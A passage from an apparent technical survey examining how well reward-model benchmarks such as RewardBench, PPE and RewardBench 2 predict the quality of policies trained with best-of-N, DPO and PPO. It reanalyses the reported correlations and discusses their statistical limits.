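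Accuracy could be a weaker predictor when it was measured on a different kind of prompt from the result. Under best-of-N, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the NDR on maths prompts, while accuracy on other kinds of prompt correlated at 0.34 at most. Under PPO, accuracy on maths prompts was the worst of five predictors of the maths result, at 0.15, and accuracy on safety prompts was the best, at 0.31. This may be because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so what it learns from one kind affects its answers to the others.

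In another test, GPT-4o rewrote a growing share of the test prompts, either rephrasing them or replacing them with new ones of the same type. Rephrasing had little effect on the correlation for best-of-N, but for PPO it fell steadily as the share of rewritten prompts grew.

Collecting more answers per prompt also raised the correlation slightly. With five answers, which yield ten pairs instead of one, it rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. The clearer benefit was that variation between test sets fell by more than half. For the same total number of answers, more answers per prompt generally worked better than more prompts.

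Extra answers take more work to label, though. Wen and colleagues simulated noisy annotators who could make only a fixed number of comparisons. Extra answers still helped predict best-of-N results but gave no significant advantage in predicting PPO results. In their ICLR slides, they leave out this exception and say that, with a fixed budget, adding answers works better than adding prompts.

They also compared accuracy with other measurements on the same five answers. One was expected calibration error, which groups pairs by the gap between their scores, then compares the reward model's accuracy in each group with the accuracy that the Bradley-Terry formula implies. It barely correlated with the results, at 0.17 for best-of-N and 0.06 for PPO. This makes sense because calibration depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect best-of-N and probably matters little for PPO without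 a KL penalty.

The highest correlations came from a rank statistic called $\xi$, at 0.68 and 0.69. With $N$ answers sorted by gold reward, and $R_i$ as the proxy's rank for the $i$-th answer, it is

$$\xi = 1 - \frac{3\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |R_{i+1} - R_i|}{N^2 - 1}$$

The lead of $\xi$ over plain accuracy is within the sampling variation. $\xi$ also has a serious flaw for this purpose, because five answers in exactly the reverse order get the same maximum score, $\xi = 0.5$, as five in perfect order.

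### Flipped labels and real errors

Experiments of this kind often add label noise, which lowers the gold reward. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% noise to the reward model's training data hurt every training algorithm in the comparison. But randomly flipped labels differ from the errors that reward models usually make.

Suppose people prefer one answer to another with probability $p$, and an experimenter flips a share $\alpha$ of all labels. The labels then favour that answer with probability

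$$p' = \alpha + (1 - 2\alpha)\,p$$

As long as $\alpha$ is below one half, $p'$ is above one half exactly when $p$ is. With unlimited data, a reward model could therefore still learn which answer people prefer, but the gaps between its scores would be smaller. If 20% of the labels are flipped, a 90% preference looks like a 74% preference, and the gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.0. With limited data, the scores also become noisier.

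Random flips don't make a reward model favour long or flattering answers, the kind of bias a policy can learn to exploit. The correlations of 0.75 and 0.61 may therefore be higher than a developer should expect from ordinary reward models. Part of the PPO correlation could also come from reward variance, since more flips lead to smaller gaps between rewards as well as lower accuracy.

Wen and colleagues also tested other kinds of error, but only with best-of-N. They trained reward models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on the same data, and another ten on increasingly large portions of the data. Accuracy predicted the results much less well for those ten, perhaps because they were too similar to one another.

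They also used public reward models to choose the best of 32 answers to chat questions from MT-Bench, and had GPT-4o grade the chosen answers. Answers chosen by reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to get better grades, although grades still differed between models with similar scores.

### The accuracy paradox

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones.

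Their data and training method come from *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023). The policy answers ambiguous factual questions using passages supplied with each question. One reward model checks each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, another checks each sentence for factual errors, and a third scores the completeness of the whole answer. Only the completeness model is trained on pairs of answers. For the other two, accuracy is the share of text segments they correctly classify as containing an error or not.

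Chen and colleagues used PPO to train three sizes of T5, an older language model, all with under a billion parameters. They built the reward models on Longformer, another older model, and varied their accuracy by training them for 2 to 5,730 steps. They then used three separate reward models to judge the resulting policies. They found that moderately accurate reward models gave the best results for all three criteria and policy sizes, and they suggest that highly accurate ones lead to overfitting.

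| Criterion | Accuracy of the reward models used for training | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 49–69% | 69.6% |
| Factuality | 64–77% | 77.8% |
| Completeness | 44–70% | 70.9% |

The main problem is that each judge was only about a percentage point more accurate than the best reward model used for training. If two models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make independent errors, they agree only 58% of the time. A policy could then score worse because it had learned something true that the judge gets wrong. If the models' errors overlap instead, the judge won't penalize the policy for exploiting the shared errors.

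Chance alone would also often put the best result at moderate accuracy. If there were ten reward models and accuracy made no difference, the most accurate one would come first only one time in ten. Across nine independent comparisons (three criteria and three policy sizes), it would have a 39% chance of never coming first. The listed settings include only one random seed, so chance differences between runs could easily decide the winner.

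Accuracy also rose with training time, which affects more than accuracy. For instance, Chen and colleagues list a single mean and standard deviation for rescaling the completeness scores. If they used these for every version of the reward model, a version with little training would have given a much weaker reward, because its scores were probably bunched together. They also stopped a run whenever the policy's KL divergence passed a threshold, so policies may have trained for different lengths of time under different reward models.

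The gains from training were also small. When Wu and colleagues trained T5-large with all three reward models, the share of sentences that the factuality model classified as error-free rose from 74.9% to 81.6%. The relevance score stayed at 51.3%.

A less accurate reward model can still be better for training under some conditions. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) give the example of a simple policy with five possible answers. The best answer has a gold reward of 1 and an initial probability of 5%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 50%, and the other three have a reward of −1. When trained on the gold reward, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer nearly every time, and it keeps doing so for a long while. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best answer, even though this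 proxy correctly orders only four of the seven pairs of answers that differ in quality.

This happens when the policy writes a mediocre answer far more often than the best one. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether anything similar explains their results, and they acknowledge that results from one dataset and one family of small policies may not generalise.

### Evidence that better reward models help

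In *Elephant in the Room*, Liu and colleagues found the expected result rather than a paradox. They used PPO to train Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, with each of four reward models of about 7 billion parameters. A larger reward model, Starling-34B, scored the resulting policies. Human raters also compared each policy's answers with the preferred answers in the test set.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the cleaned test set | RewardBench average | Policy's score from Starling-34B | Human verdict: win / tie / lose |
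|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 46.3% | 59.2 | −8.5 | 51 / 24 / 25 |
| Ziya-7B | 70.2% | 66.0 | −8.2 | 58 / 20 / 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 72.0% | 64.0 | −7.7 | 80 / 12 / 8 |
| Starling-7B | 78.2% | 74.7 | −7.5 | 80 / 18 / 2 |

The four policies' scores follow the order of accuracy on the cleaned test set, a match that would happen by chance one time in 24. Starling-34B might favour a policy trained on its smaller relative, but GPT-4 ranked the policies in the same order, and the human verdicts largely agree. RewardBench would have ranked Ziya above Pythia, although Pythia's policy was clearly better. On helpfulness prompts alone, however, Pythia's policy scored higher than Starling-7B's (−7.2 against −7.5), although Pythia was less accurate there.

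The comparison covers a wide range of accuracy, so it is little help in choosing between reward models at, say, 78% and 80%. It also lacks a result for Alpaca-7B before PPO. Human raters preferred the Beaver-trained policy's answers twice as often as the test set's, even though Beaver did worse than guessing on that test set. Perhaps Alpaca's answers were already better than those in the dataset, and training with Beaver made them worse.

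Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, and the average reward during training didn't predict how good the resulting policy was. Beaver gave the highest average reward and produced the worst policy, while Starling-7B gave the lowest and produced the best.

Liu and colleagues saw the same pattern with PRO, a method that trains a language model on answers ranked by a reward model instead of using reinforcement learning. With GPT-4 as the judge, a policy trained with Starling-34B (80% accuracy) beat one trained with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia reward model (59%) on every test set. Training with DPO on their cleaned preference data instead of the original also raised a Pythia policy's score from −10.1 to −9.4 and a LLaMA policy's from −9.3 to −9.0.

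### Thirteen public reward models and two judges

Shang and colleagues ran a larger test in 2026 with realistic reward models. They used RLOO to train each of four small policies three times with each of 13 public reward models, and used ArmoRM as the gold reward. They measured accuracy on answers to the training prompts and on RewardBench 2 without its Ties domain, using ArmoRM to label both sets of answers. Their results for individual reward models give the following rank correlations between accuracy and the gain in gold reward.

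| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.18 |

With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Only the −0.89 does, and it has the wrong sign. The reward models with the highest accuracy on RewardBench 2 produced the smallest gains for OLMo.

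These correlations are far below Wen and colleagues' 0.61 for PPO. Some of the difference probably comes from the narrower range of accuracy, from 78% to 86% on the training prompts. The reward models also differed in base model, size and training data, so they could make quite different mistakes at the same accuracy.

One of them, internlm2-1_8b-reward, was 82.8% accurate on the training prompts. It gave OLMo the largest gain of all 13 (0.28) but lowered the gold reward of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct by 1.9. A GPT-4 judge preferred the trained Llama policy's answers to the original's only 0.9% of the time, so the drop wasn't specific to ArmoRM. The least accurate reward model on the training prompts, RM-Gemma-2B, gave the second-largest gain for both OLMo and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

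Accuracy can predict the result much better when the test resembles the intended use. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports using GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the policies' results. Accuracy on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness, explained over 60%, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.77. The same team assembled the training prompts and the benchmark, so this may be a favourable case.

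The choice of gold model can matter just as much. Shang and colleagues repeated the Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct experiment with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the gold reward and ArmoRM among the proxies. The correlation between accuracy on the training prompts and the gold gain rose from −0.11 to 0.76.

Five of the 13 proxies in that experiment were smaller or similar-sized Skywork-V2 models, and they took the top five places. Of these, the most accurate, at 89.6%, gained 0.504, while one with 87.8% accuracy gained 0.533. Gains varied by about 0.1 between runs, so that difference means little. Accuracy mainly separated the gold model's relatives from the other reward models. In Wen and colleagues' main experiment, every proxy was a close relative of the gold model, with the same base model and training pairs apart from the flipped labels.

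## What did the test of nine reward models on Chatbot Arena find?

When one reward model judges the work of another, the choice of judge can change the result. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used human votes instead. They trained one language model with each of nine reward models, put the resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, a public website, and collected votes on their answers. They also tested which cheaper measurements of the reward models predicted how well the policies did in the voting. A reward model's accuracy on human votes was the best predictor, while higher RewardBench scores went with worse results, but nine reward models are too few to tell how strong either relationship is.

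The cheaper measurements make up a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Frick and colleagues, who presented it at ICLR in 2025, call it the first reward-model benchmark explicitly linked to which models people prefer after RLHF.

### Votes and checked answers

PPE has two datasets. One comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where a user types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous language models and votes for the better one. Frick and colleagues sampled 50,000 votes on 20 popular models, with each model appearing about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and harmful conversations, and kept 16,038 votes. About 55% of the prompts are in English, and the rest are in more than a hundred other languages.

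They favoured models that had already been through RLHF because they expected these to be harder for a reward model to tell apart. The best reward model they tested, Athene-RM-70B, agreed with 66.6% of the votes, excluding ties. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently just prefers the longer answer, agreed with 59.8%, but with only 6.1% of the votes in which the shorter answer won.

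The other dataset has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests, each with 32 answers that a program has checked. The tests are MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can verify). One of four small or medium-sized language models generated all 32 answers to each prompt. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the answers were correct, because such prompts are of little use for judging a reward model.

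The mistakes in this dataset are therefore ones that language models make naturally. A reward model also can't succeed by recognising which language model wrote an answer.

### Twelve ways to score a reward model

Frick and colleagues calculated seven metrics from the votes. The simplest is pair accuracy. Three others compare whole language models, using the win rates that a reward model's choices imply for every pairing of the 20 models. The team ranked the models by these win rates and compared the ranking with the human one, using the Spearman and Kendall correlations. They also compared the win rates themselves with the human ones. The remaining three metrics concern confidence, such as how many pairs of language models the reward model can separate with statistical confidence, and whether those results match the human ones.

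They calculated five metrics from the checked answers. For pair accuracy, they drew five pairs per prompt, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. They also calculated the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), the probability that a random correct answer scores above a random incorrect one. The two answers may come from different prompts, so the team first rescaled each prompt's scores to run from 0 to 1.

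The other three metrics come from the best-of-K curve. To draw it, the team took K of the 32 answers at random, let the reward model choose its favourite, and recorded how often the favourite was correct. They repeated this for every K from 1 to 32. With K = 1 the reward model has no choice, so the curve starts at the language model's own success rate, $p$. With K = 2 it depends only on $p$ and the pair accuracy $a$:

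$$\text{score}(2) \approx p^2 + 2p(1-p)\,a$$

The first term covers draws with two correct answers, where either choice is right, and the second covers draws with one correct and one incorrect answer. If 40% of the answers are correct, a reward model that picks at random scores 40%, one with 69% accuracy scores 49%, and a perfect one scores 64%.

For larger K, the curve can reveal errors that barely lower pair accuracy. Suppose 16 of the 32 answers are correct, and a reward model ranks them perfectly except for one wrong answer, which it puts first. It misorders 16 of the 256 pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer, so its accuracy is 94%. Its best-of-K score rises from 50% at K = 1 to 84% at K = 4. The score then falls to zero at K = 32 because the draw always includes the overrated answer, which is an example of overoptimisation within a fixed set of answers.

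Real curves can bend the same way, most visibly on MBPP-Plus. When InternLM2-7B-Reward chose among Claude 3 Haiku's answers, its average score over the five tests peaked at 56.5% but was 46.2% at K = 32. PPE records each curve's peak and final score, along with a loss that amounts to how often the reward model chose a wrong answer when a correct one was available, averaged over all values of K.

### Nine training runs

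The team chose nine popular, recent, general-purpose reward models that did well on RewardBench, again because they expected these to be hard to tell apart. They tested only nine because of the cost.

Every run started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta. The team took 7,000 prompts from the Arena votes, 500 from MMLU-Pro and 500 from MATH, and sampled 16 answers to each from this starting model. They varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the text is, to make the answers more diverse. All nine reward models scored the same 128,000 answers.

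For each prompt, the highest-scoring answer became the chosen one. The team picked the rejected answer's rank at random and used the same rank for all nine reward models, so that luck couldn't favour any of them. They then trained the initial policy with DPO on each of the nine sets of 8,000 preference pairs. This is best-of-16 selection followed by training on the result, so the policies had little chance to exploit errors in the reward models.

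Over six days in September 2024, Arena users compared answers from the nine trained policies and three untrained Llama models. About 6,100 people cast 12,190 votes, and they saw a model's name only after voting. Frick and colleagues turned the votes into Arena scores with the Bradley-Terry model. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 400-point lead over another has 10 to 1 odds of being preferred.

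### Four reward models helped

| Reward model used for training | Arena score (95% interval) | Accuracy on Arena votes | Accuracy on checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 (1206–1226) | 66.6% | 69% |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 (1199–1219) | 64.6% | 62% |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 1204 (1194–1212) | 62.1% | 60% |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 1200 (1191–1209) | 59.1% | 64% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 (1181–1198) | 60.6% | 61% |
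| *None (initial policy)* | 1178 (1168–1187) | – | – |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 (1166–1185) | 62.4% | 61% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 (1163–1182) | 56.6% | 56% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 1173 (1163–1182) | 61.0% | 63% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 1172 (1163–1180) | 59.3% | 61% |

Training with Athene-RM-70B gave the best result of the nine runs. It raised the score by 38 points, which means that users would prefer the trained policy's answer to the original's about 55% of the time. This closed about three quarters of the gap between the original policy and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times the size, which scored 1228.

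The intervals are too wide to rank the nine policies from first to ninth. The top four policies have overlapping intervals, and all four clearly beat the initial policy. The bottom four can't be distinguished from one another or from the initial policy, so their reward models apparently didn't help. ArmoRM's policy falls between the two groups.

A reward model's size did not predict how good a policy it would train. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, by far the largest, came last. The policy trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 31 points higher than the one trained with the 20-billion-parameter version, although the two reward models' accuracy on the votes differed by only one percentage point. The larger version was more accurate on the checked answers.

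Longer answers and heavier formatting explain little of the gains. The team recalculated the Arena scores with a statistical adjustment for length and Markdown formatting. After the adjustment, the policy trained with Athene-RM-70B led the initial policy by 32 points instead of 38, and the one trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward led it by 24 instead of 26. The order of the policies hardly changed.

### Which measurements predicted the votes?

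Frick and colleagues report that pair accuracy on the Arena votes best predicted the Arena score, and that rankings of whole models were almost useless for predicting it. They give a correlation of 0.77 between PPE and the Arena scores. Recalculated from the published accuracy figures, the correlation is 0.71 across all prompts and ranges by category from 0.57 (maths) to 0.79 (coding). The 0.77 may therefore refer to a particular category or come from a slightly different calculation.

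The table shows recalculated correlations for eight of the measurements. The last column leaves out the two Athene models, which have the highest accuracy on the votes and produced the two best policies.

| Measurement | All nine | Without Athene |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Arena votes | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Accuracy on checked answers, average of five tests | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| AUC on checked answers | 0.63 | 0.31 |
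| Best-of-K score | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Share of model pairs separated with confidence | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| Match with human win rates | 0.33 | −0.42 |
| Agreement of confident verdicts | 0.12 | −0.60 |
| Match with the human ranking of 20 models (Spearman) | −0.05 | −0.62 |

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, in the bottom row, had the lowest accuracy of the nine on individual votes, at 56.6%, which is worse than always preferring the longer answer. Yet its ranking of the 20 language models matched the human ranking most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.95. This is possible because each language model appears in about 1,600 votes. If the reward model's errors have little to do with which language model wrote the answer, they mostly cancel out over that many comparisons.

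That ability is of little use in training, where all 16 answers to a prompt come from the same language model. The reward model has to pick the best of Llama's answers, and being able to rank GPT-4 generally above Llama doesn't help. Frick and colleagues make the related point that accuracy measures performance on each pair, while rankings combine thousands of pairs into one result. LMArena suggests using accuracy to choose a reward model for training, and the ranking correlation to choose an automatic judge for comparing finished models.

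The advantage of votes over checked answers is much less certain. Their correlations are nearly the same, at 0.71 for votes and 0.66 for checked answers, and the order reverses without Athene. Of the five tests with checked answers, MATH predicted best, as Frick and colleagues also report. Accuracy on its pairs correlated with the Arena score at 0.75, and at 0.58 without Athene, while the correlations for GPQA and IFEval were below 0.2 even with all nine reward models. Among the six categories of Arena votes, however, maths prompts predicted worst. This disagreement about maths probably reflects noise in the comparison between categories.

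The coding results show most clearly that the two datasets measure different things. On MBPP-Plus, Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B preferred the working program in 74% of pairs, while InternLM2-7B-Reward did so in only 44%, which is worse than guessing. On Arena votes about coding, InternLM2-7B-Reward scored higher, at 63.5% to 59.8%. The policies trained with the two reward models ended up within four points of each other.

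### The weakest category

The team also tried different ways to combine results from the six categories of Arena prompts: hard, easy, instruction following, coding, maths, and prompts where the two answers were similar. They rescaled the results in each category to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across the reward models. Then they used a low, middle or high value from each reward model's six results as its overall score. For nearly every metric, lower values predicted the Arena scores better. When the metric was accuracy, the correlation reached 0.80 using a value near the bottom of the range.

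Because of the rescaling, a reward model's weakest category is the one where it does worst compared with the other reward models, even if its raw accuracy is lower in another category. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward tied for third on instruction following, at 61.9%, but its 57.9% on coding was the second lowest of the nine. Its average doesn't show that weakness, and the policy trained with it ranked last.

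Recalculating from the published category scores gives a correlation of 0.76 for the weakest category and 0.71 for the average. Without the Athene models, the figures are 0.42 and 0.28. The difference is in the same direction as the team's finding, but nine reward models are too few to show that a difference of this size is real. An obvious exception is Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B, which was below average in all six categories but still produced the fourth-best policy.

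Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak during training. That explanation would suit PPO better than this experiment, which used DPO on a fixed set of answers. A simpler explanation is that a reward model with one weak category mislabels many of the pairs in that category, and training on those pairs also makes the policy's answers to other prompts worse. The experiment doesn't test either explanation.

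### Why did RewardBench point the other way?

RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena scores. RewardBench and PPE both measure pair accuracy with the same formula, so the experiment can't be evidence for or against accuracy in general. The difference must come from the pairs, the labels, or how these reward models were built and selected.

PPE's pairs are closer to the task than RewardBench's. A reward model can get many RewardBench pairs right by recognising the stronger language model's style, but in this test it had to choose among 16 answers in the same model's style. PPE's checked answers pose almost the same problem, and its votes compare 20 fairly good models. Its prompts also resemble those used in training, and its voters come from the same website as the people who judged the policies.

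The team picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, so the scores covered a narrow range. Within such a group, a slightly higher score may reflect tuning to the benchmark more than better judgement. Skywork's training data, for instance, contained hundreds of RewardBench prompts, and neither of the two Skywork reward models in this test improved the policy. Because the team left out bad reward models, RewardBench could still be useful for detecting them, despite the negative correlation among leading ones.

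These results suggest that accuracy can be informative when the test pairs resemble the choices the reward model will make in training and the labels come from the people the policy is meant to please. The earlier experiment on cultural awareness also supports this. But PPE differs from RewardBench in its prompts, answers and labels, so the Arena experiment can't show which difference matters most.

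### How much can nine reward models show?

Fisher's method gives a rough margin of error for a correlation. It converts the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its errors are approximately normal:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For $r = 0.77$ and $n = 9$, $z$ is 1.02 with a standard error of 0.41. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives a 95% interval from 0.22 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be weak or nearly perfect. The interval is 0.09 to 0.93 for the recalculated correlation of 0.71, and −0.60 to 0.85 for the correlation of 0.28 without the Athene models.

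Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the reward models as independent, but six of the nine come in pairs from the same developer. Frick and colleagues also show 74 correlations in their two main charts, which cover five metrics on five tests and seven metrics on seven categories of votes. With nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and about four of the 74 would do so by chance even if none of the metrics had any predictive value. The highest of the 74 correlations therefore probably overstates the true relationship.

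Accuracy on the votes has a clearly positive correlation in all six categories, which supports the paper. But the six results are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because the nine reward models have similar relative accuracy in each category, so the results largely repeat one another.

Random variation in the votes is a smaller problem. Each Arena score has a standard error of about 5 points, and the nine scores have a standard deviation of 17, so voting noise accounts for less than a tenth of the variance. Doubling the number of votes would barely have narrowed the interval around the correlation, and adding reward models would have narrowed it far more. But the team trained only one policy per reward model, so chance differences between training runs add an unmeasured amount of noise.

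The dependence on Athene is more troubling, because four of PPE's nine authors also helped build the Athene models. Wang (2025), in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025*, notes this overlap and says it is unclear whether Athene-RM-70B was trained on data like PPE's. Wang also has a stake, as lead author of the work that Frick and colleagues cite for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, the reward model that came last.

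The voting was blind, so the overlap couldn't have affected the votes. But if the developers did train Athene on votes from the Arena or something similar, it would be good at both predicting Arena votes and producing policies that Arena users like. The correlation would then be real, but it would mainly show that it helps to train a reward model on the judgements of the people who will use the policy. It would be weak evidence that accuracy on Arena votes predicts success with, say, doctors or programmers.

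The 7,000 Arena prompts used for training also came from the same pool of 50,000 votes as PPE's 16,038. Frick and colleagues say they kept PPE's questions out of the MMLU-Pro and MATH prompts, but mention no such rule for the Arena prompts. Any overlap makes this a favourable setting for PPE, though it wouldn't be cheating, since the reward models were already finished.

A developer choosing among the seven other reward models would have had mixed results. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest accuracy on Arena votes, but its policy scored 1176, below the average of 1184 for the seven. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B had the highest accuracy on checked answers, and its policy scored 1200. A developer who compared the models by their weakest categories would have chosen InternLM2-7B-Reward, whose policy had the best score, 1204. But that model's lead over the Skywork model in this comparison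 was so small that a different sample of votes could have reversed it.

Frick and colleagues trained only one base model, and only with DPO. They warn that PPO may suffer more from overoptimisation or need different qualities in a reward model. They suggest that the best-of-K metrics, which did comparatively poorly here, may be more useful for methods like PPO. They also acknowledge that PPE's contents could leak into training data, and propose periodically replacing the votes with fresh ones.

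### Later use of the benchmark

PPE has become a standard test, largely because of this one experiment. Liu and colleagues, in their work on Skywork-Reward-V2, describe it as a reliable benchmark because of its strong reported correlation with RLHF results. *S2J* (2025), which trains generative reward models, uses it as one of four benchmarks. Citing the correlation again or using PPE more widely doesn't add evidence that it predicts how well a policy will perform.

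Wang has particular doubts about the half of the benchmark that uses checked answers. A developer could generate answers to the same five public tests, check them and train a reward model on the results, which would raise the model's PPE score without making it better at anything else. He also questions how useful this half is, because a developer who can check answers with a program can use that check as the reward.

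No one appears to have published a repeat of the Arena experiment with new reward models and new votes. Such experiments take a lot of computing power, even without human judges. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) compares a new reward model with several existing ones by training policies with PPO, and reports that most runs took about 48 hours on 32 data-centre GPUs.

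The most comparable later experiments gave less encouraging results, but they used other benchmarks, other judges and reinforcement learning instead of DPO. Shang and colleagues found no consistent link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained with it. Malik and colleagues found that PPO produced similarly good policies with all the reasonably accurate reward models they tried.

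## Why do benchmark scores predict best-of-N selection better than PPO training?

Picking the best of several answers is nearly the same task as a benchmark question, while in PPO the reward model has to guide a policy whose answers keep changing. Malik and colleagues compared RewardBench 2 scores with results from both uses. The scores predicted best-of-16 results well. For PPO, they separated very bad reward models from decent ones but didn't show which decent one would train the best policy, and some of the highest-scoring reward models trained poor policies.

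### Choosing among 16 answers

The selection experiment used Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from Ai2 trained on example answers but not on preferences. It generated 16 answers to each prompt from seven tests: GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), HumanEval+ (code), IFEval (checkable instructions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), PopQA (facts) and AlpacaEval 2 (chat). Each of 113 reward models selected its highest-scoring answer to each prompt, and the team graded these selections as if they were Tulu's only answers. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests.

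The Factuality domain predicted the results best, perhaps because spotting false statements helps with many kinds of tasks. The Math domain predicted mathematics and coding results especially well. Focus and Ties predicted less well, but none of the seven tests directly measures the skills those two domains cover. IFEval and PopQA were the hardest tests to predict, and they also correlated less with the other tests.

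The choice of language model probably helped the benchmark predict best-of-N results. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but more of these models' 16 answers were correct, so the choice between answers mattered less. With those models, a reward model's result on one test no longer predicted its results on the others. A developer who selects among a strong chat model's answers should therefore expect a correlation below 0.87.

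### Seventeen PPO runs

For the training experiment, the team used 17 of the reward models they had trained. Every run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from Ai2's preference data for Tulu 3, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁷ and a KL penalty of 0.05. For each reward model, the team tried several settings and reported the highest average score that any checkpoint reached on nine tests. The initial policy averaged 54.1. Tulu 3 8B DPO, which Ai2 had trained on the same preference data without a reward model, averaged 60.3.

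| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with Tulu's preference data (three also with Skywork's) | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately bad ones | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu 3 8B SFT, with only Skywork's data | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

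The last two columns average different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

The nine reward models in the first row differ by almost 19 points on RewardBench 2, but their policies differ by only 1.2 points and all score about as well as the DPO model. Even that small difference may be chance, since two of the nine had the same base model, data and training settings, and their policies scored 59.5 and 60.3. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score trained a policy that scored 60.2, while the one with the highest benchmark score trained a policy that scored 59.8.

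The paper's abstract calls the benchmark "highly correlated with downstream performance", and the ICLR version, *RewardEval*, keeps the claim. This is fair for best-of-16. Across the 17 reward models, the published figures give RewardBench 2 scores a correlation of 0.91 with best-of-16 results and 0.72 with PPO results. But without the three deliberately bad reward models, the correlation falls to 0.65 for best-of-16 and becomes negative for PPO, at −0.72. The paper's conclusion makes a more careful claim than its abstract, that a good benchmark score is necessary for successful RLHF but not sufficient.

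Malik and colleagues found the same gap with other benchmarks. The table gives correlations recalculated from their figures, excluding the three bad reward models.

| Benchmark | Correlation with best-of-16 | Correlation with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.65 | −0.72 |
| RewardBench | 0.43 | −0.81 |
| RM-Bench | 0.81 | −0.72 |
| PPE, human votes | 0.88 | −0.29 |
| PPE, checked answers | 0.85 | −0.72 |

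The negative correlations come mostly from the five reward models in the last two rows of the previous table, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful in general. Among the nine reward models on the plateau, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is −0.26, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Selecting an answer and learning from a score

In best-of-16, the reward model chooses among 16 answers to each GSM8K problem and is scored on whether its choice is correct. This is an accuracy test like RewardBench 2, with 16 options instead of four, so a high correlation between the two is not surprising. After PPO, the policy answers the test questions without the reward model. A reward model that recognises correct solutions then helps only if training on its scores for other prompts improves the policy's answers on the test.

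Best-of-16 also stays close to the initial policy, while PPO moves away from it. A reward model can therefore rank the initial policy's answers well and still make the policy worse during PPO training.

The 17 runs support this. The best-of-16 answers came from the model that PPO started from, so the best-of-16 results show how well each reward model judged that model's answers. Yet among the 14 reward models that weren't deliberately bad, those with better best-of-16 results tended to have worse PPO results, with a correlation of −0.54. A benchmark made of the starting model's answers would probably still have predicted best-of-N selection better than PPO training.

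Errors on answers that the policy rarely writes can also lower a benchmark score without affecting PPO much. Shang and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy trained with exact gradients. If the proxy and gold rewards differ only on answers that are rare enough under the initial policy, training on either reward for a fixed time gives nearly the same policy. The highest probability these answers can have for this to hold shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one.

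### An earlier plateau

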